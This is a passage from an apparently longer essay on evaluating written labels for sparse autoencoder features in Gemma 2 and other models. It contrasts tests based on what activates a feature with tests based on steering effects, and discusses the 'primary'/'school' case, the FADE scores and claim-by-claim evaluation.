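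Labels written from activating passages usually won the input test and lost the output test, often by as much as 15 to 30 percentage points. Labels based on both kinds of evidence generally did best on both tests, and for Gemma 2 they beat the best single kind by 6 to 10 points. The main exception was Transluce's neuron labels, which did slightly better on the input test, presumably because Transluce had selected them by simulation score.

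Some of the combined labels' advantage may come from their length. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that a longer description gives the model writing the sentences more chances to include a word that activates the feature. A label that is far too broad can also pass the input test if a few of its sentences happen to activate the feature. A standard based on description length would at least penalize the extra words.

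Disagreement between the two kinds of label is often mild. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared them by hand for 100 features of Gemma 2:

- For 41 features, the two labels were similar.
- For 23, the label for effects was a more general version of the label for inputs.
- For another 23, the labels covered different aspects of the feature and made sense together. One such feature was active on references to political events and milestones, and its logit-lens tokens concerned days, weeks and months.
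- For 13, there was no clear relation.

The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so these figures probably understate how often the two kinds of label conflict. A large share of features, perhaps a majority, seem to need separate descriptions of their inputs and effects, or at least a single, more careful one.

### Choosing features to steer

The difference matters to anyone who picks features from a catalogue. Arad and colleagues used the output score to choose features for AxBench, the steering benchmark on which Wu and colleagues had found SAEs weaker than simple baselines. In layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Wu and colleagues' SAE features had scored 0.191. Arad and colleagues raised this to 0.546 by using only features with an output score of at least 0.1. That is fairly close to the 0.602 that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA, but far below the 1.075 for a written instruction.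 In layer 31, the result rose from 0.140 to 0.470.

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but the choice of features accounts for only part of it. Their run without any filter already scored 0.293 in layer 20 and 0.387 in layer 31, so filtering multiplied the scores by about 1.9 and 1.2. The filtered average also covers only the concepts whose features passed, while the baselines' averages cover all of them. The filter doesn't help someone who needs to steer a concept whose feature failed. Still, in a related experiment that counted listed tokens in steered text, discarding features with low output scores roughly doubled the count, while discarding the same number at random made no significant difference.

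Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, explain why activations are an unreliable guide to effects. They study statistics that researchers use to find features for a behaviour, such as the correlation between a feature's activation and the probability of an answer. In one example, two numbers inside a model are always equal on natural prompts, and the answer depends only on the second. The first number predicts the answer perfectly, but changing it alone does not affect the answer.

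The general result concerns what they call the attribution of an edit, its approximate effect on the output:

$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H)^{\top} \nabla F(H)\big]$$

Here $H$ is the activation vector, $\Delta(H)$ is the edit, and the gradient $\nabla F(H)$ gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each activation. Guo and colleagues prove that if the edit, on average, moves the activations in a direction in which they never vary on natural prompts, then without further assumptions about the model, data on activations and outputs are compatible with any value of $\alpha$, positive or negative. In their experiments, nearly all of a typical steering edit lay outside the observed range of variation, although they analysed at most eleven prompts in each group.

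Guo and colleagues give the example of the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", for which Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. An activation-based method ranked one feature first for this kind of task, but ablating that feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability to 0.403. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, so it shows that this can happen but not how often.

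Overall, for ablations that had some effect, predictions from gradients got the direction of the effect right in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, while predictions from linear probes trained on activations did so in only 17 to 35 percent. The probes scored below 50 percent because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. The probes read only the last token of the prompt, so they predicted no effect for any feature that was active only on earlier tokens.

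The gradient results are much better than those of the attribution methods that Xie and Al-Moubayed tested, perhaps because Guo and colleagues computed the gradient for the exact edit they then made. The gradient approximation failed for most features when they steered at five times the highest activation they had observed.

Guo and colleagues' argument seems to apply to written labels too, though they didn't study them. An explainer that sees only activating passages has only correlational evidence about a feature's effect. Its label may still describe that effect correctly, because features often promote what they respond to, but that would be a lucky or well-informed guess.

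### "School school"

The "primary" feature fails the output test because the steered model rarely writes "primary". At a high steering strength, it continued "She saw a" with "school" over and over, and twice wrote "primary school". Arad and colleagues comment that the model writes as if the previous word had been "primary".

This is roughly what should happen if the label is right. A language model predicts the next token, and the word after "primary" is often "school" and almost never "primary". A feature in layer 8 that marks the current word as "primary" should therefore make later layers raise the probability of "school". If the edit applies at every token, as is common in steering, each new word is also marked as "primary", so the model writes "school" again. The experiment is evidence against the tester's assumption that a feature for a word makes the model write that word, but not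 against the label.

It even gives some support to the label as a claim about what the feature represents. Raising the feature seems to make the feature misrepresent the text in Harding's sense, because the model continues the text as though it contained "primary" when it doesn't.

The scoring rule does not capture this because it counts only tokens on the logit-lens list. Feature 6820 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B shows how much the output score depends on that list. The feature is active on "contact", with an input score of 0.87, and steering it produces text about "the lenses of the lenses". "Lenses" is on its list, some way below the spellings of "contact", and the feature's output score is 0.22. If "school" had been on the list for the "primary" feature, that feature would presumably have scored better too.

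Other features follow the same pattern. Steering a feature for "long" produced "term", and steering one for "enter" produced "into". Arad and colleagues measured the pattern with pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur together with how often they would by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(a, b) = \log_2 \frac{p(a, b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Suppose "contact" is one word in 10,000, "lenses" is one in 100,000, and the pair occurs once per million words. By chance, the pair would occur only once per billion words, so its pointwise mutual information (PMI) is $\log_2 1000$, or about 10. Regardless of their output scores, features with high input scores tended to produce words that had a high PMI with the feature's top token. Arad and colleagues had PMI values for only 100 to 200 word pairs per model, but the result makes it less likely that "school school" was an accident.

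The explanation is still tentative because it came after the result, and a model steered that hard may write odd things for many reasons. Arad and colleagues also show texts with no apparent connection to the features for three other features with high input scores, such as one for "engineers". However, they generated those texts at the lowest steering strength they tried, so the examples hardly test the explanation.

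A better experiment would state the prediction beforehand. A researcher could raise the feature and record the model's next-token probabilities after "She saw a", then record them after "She saw a primary" without any edit. If the two sets were close, and much closer than when other features were raised, that would be good evidence that the feature stands for the word. The comparison could also show that the label is too broad. A feature for "primary" in general should promote "election" and "care" as well as "school", but the steered text mentions only schools and education.

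The standards may disagree about "hair" in the opposite direction from "primary". Suppose feature 8827 is active on the word before "hair", such as "long" in "her long hair". Its input score would then be zero, even though every activating passage mentioned hair. The label would pass a detection test but fail a simulation test, which requires the right tokens. Cammarata's Titanic neuron was confusing for a similar reason, since it was often active before the word "boat".

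A few more words in the label could remove most of the conflict for both features. "The word 'primary' has just appeared" and "the word 'hair' is likely to come next" each imply something about both inputs and effects. Changing the timing in a label would not reconcile "business competition" with "war", because a reader who knew only one of them would have no reason to expect the other.

### Putting the causal test first

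One response to these cases is to judge labels by the feature's effects. On this view, "hair" is the correct label for feature 8827 because it describes what the feature does, and a label that describes only what activates a feature is at best a clue. Much of the evidence supports this view for people who want to edit models. Arad and colleagues found that input scores helped little in choosing features to steer, and Guo and colleagues explain why. A component that is active on the right text but doesn't affect the output also can't explain anything the model wrote.

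But under this response, a tester who looked only for the word "primary" would have rejected the description "primary". A defender can rightly reply that the prediction was wrong and that a good causal test would look for "school". To make that prediction, though, the tester needs to know that the feature marks the current word, which is a fact about its inputs. The causal test can't come first if the tester has to describe the inputs before knowing what effect to look for.

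The other difficulty is that an edit can work through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues give a numerical example of the misleading edit that Makelov and colleagues described. A layer contains three numbers, and the output is the sum of the second and third. On input A the numbers are (2, 0, 1), so the output is 1. On input B they are all 0, and so is the output. A researcher chooses the direction (1, 1, 0) and copies the activation along it from A to B. The part of A that lies along this direction is (1, 1, 0), so B's numbers become (1, 1, 0) and its output becomes 1, as for A. The direction therefore passes a causal test, even though the model's output of 1 on A came entirely from the third number, which the edit didn't change.

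Defenders of the causal test can ask for more controls, such as editing the first two numbers separately. Changing the first alone would do nothing, and the second is 0 on both inputs, so the researcher would discover the mistake. With enough controls, the causal test becomes a good test of how the model works, but an auditor who wants an alarm for mentions of hair needs to know what activates a feature. Feature 8827 could be a poor choice for the alarm even though it steers well.

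### Requiring several scores together

Another response is to demand success on several tests at once. *FADE*, a 2025 evaluation framework, gives every label four scores, which its creators consider necessary and sufficient for judging whether a label fits a feature:

- Clarity is high if text that a model writes to fit the label activates the feature more strongly than random text does.
- Responsiveness is high if existing text that fits the label activates the feature more strongly than text that doesn't.
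- Purity is high if the text that strongly activates the feature nearly all fits the label.
- Faithfulness is high if changing the feature's activation can make the model write more text that fits the label.

For faithfulness, the framework multiplies the feature's activation by factors from −50 to 50 and measures the share of the model's continuations that express the concept. If $R_0$ is that share with the feature switched off and $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any factor, the score is

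$$\frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\, 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If 10 percent of continuations express the concept with the feature off and at most 28 percent do with steering, faithfulness is 0.18 / 0.9, or 0.2.

Separate scores are useful because they show what is wrong with a label. One feature responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label was "belt". Responsiveness and purity were high because passages that activated the feature did contain the word, but clarity was low because most new sentences about belts didn't activate it. A researcher who saw only the purity score would have kept the label. Among Transluce's labels for Llama neurons, the tenth with the highest simulation scores did only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

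No method of writing labels did best on every measure. For SAE features of Gemma 2 2B, labels that listed logit-lens tokens had the highest average faithfulness, 0.29, compared with 0.21 for labels written from activating passages. But the token lists scored 0.38 on clarity, compared with 0.57 for the best labels written from passages. This agrees with what Gur-Arieh and colleagues found using different tests.

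The main objection to requiring high scores on all four is that it assumes a single concept both activates a feature and appears in the output when someone turns the feature up. This is one of the framework's stated assumptions, with the caveat that it won't always hold. The assumption fails for "business competition", a label that would probably score low on faithfulness however well it described the inputs. A strict rule would leave that feature with no correct label, although people can describe it well.

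To save compute, the framework runs the faithfulness test only if clarity and responsiveness both reach a threshold, which was 0.5 in the experiments. A feature like the "reputation" one, whose effects are clear but whose inputs are hard to describe, could miss the threshold and so skip the one test on which it should do well. The threshold also complicates the comparison of 0.29 with 0.21, because each method's labels would have qualified for the test on a different set of features. Lowering the threshold takes more compute, but researchers probably should lower it when they are looking for features to steer.

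Combining two concepts in one label avoids assuming a single concept, but it makes the label ambiguous. If a catalogue lists the business feature as "business competition; war", a reader might expect the feature to be active on accounts of the Battle of the Somme. Sentences about battles might not activate it, but the label could still pass Gur-Arieh and colleagues' input test because the sentences about business could raise the average enough. The catalogue needs to state which half describes the inputs and which the effects.

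### Judging each description by its own claim

Once a label's parts are marked in this way, it seems natural to test each part separately, as Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend after surveying 138 studies of SAEs. They require a description of when a feature is active to make correct predictions on new passages, both active and inactive, and preferably on hard negatives that also rule out similar features. A claim about the feature's role in the model's computation needs an intervention that has the predicted effect. Controls for the autoencoder's errors and checks on other pathways strengthen the support for that claim.

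By this approach, "business competition" and "war" can both be correct, and a failed output test doesn't count against a claim about inputs. The approach also accounts for usefulness, which depends on the task. Lamsiyah and colleagues compare a project that removed information about a text's language to improve search across languages with another that strengthened such information to control which language a model wrote in. The same kind of feature interfered with the first task but was essential to the second.

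A label is too easy to defend if its author can decide what it claims after seeing the test results. If "war" fails a test of inputs, its author can say that it was always meant as a claim about effects, and if it fails that test too, as a claim about something else. Stating the claim before running the test prevents this. If someone publishes the label "promotes talk of war", for example, a steering experiment could prove them wrong. Most catalogue labels don't state a claim in this way, so at present they are harder to refute than they should be.

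A more serious objection is that separate verdicts can leave out how a feature's inputs and effects are connected. People who study a feature usually want to know what job it does, and "active on business competition" plus "promotes talk of war" doesn't quite describe one. But researchers can test the connection too. They could turn the feature down in passages about companies bidding against each other and check whether "bidding war" becomes less likely, then do the same in passages about military history. If the effect appeared only in the business passages, that would justify the longer description.

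Even when claims are judged separately, evidence for one can bear on another. The prediction that "primary" should promote "school" came from combining a claim about inputs with ordinary knowledge of English. If careful steering had produced "banana" instead, that would have been a reason to recheck the inputs.

This seems the best of the three responses because it keeps what is valuable in the other two. A claim about effects still has to pass a causal test, and a catalogue can still print several scores. But entries become longer, and some will have gaps. The entry for feature 9508 would state that it is active on "primary" and that raising it seems to make the model continue as though "primary" had just appeared. The entry for feature 8827 would state that it promotes "hair", with the inputs left blank until someone tests a description of them.
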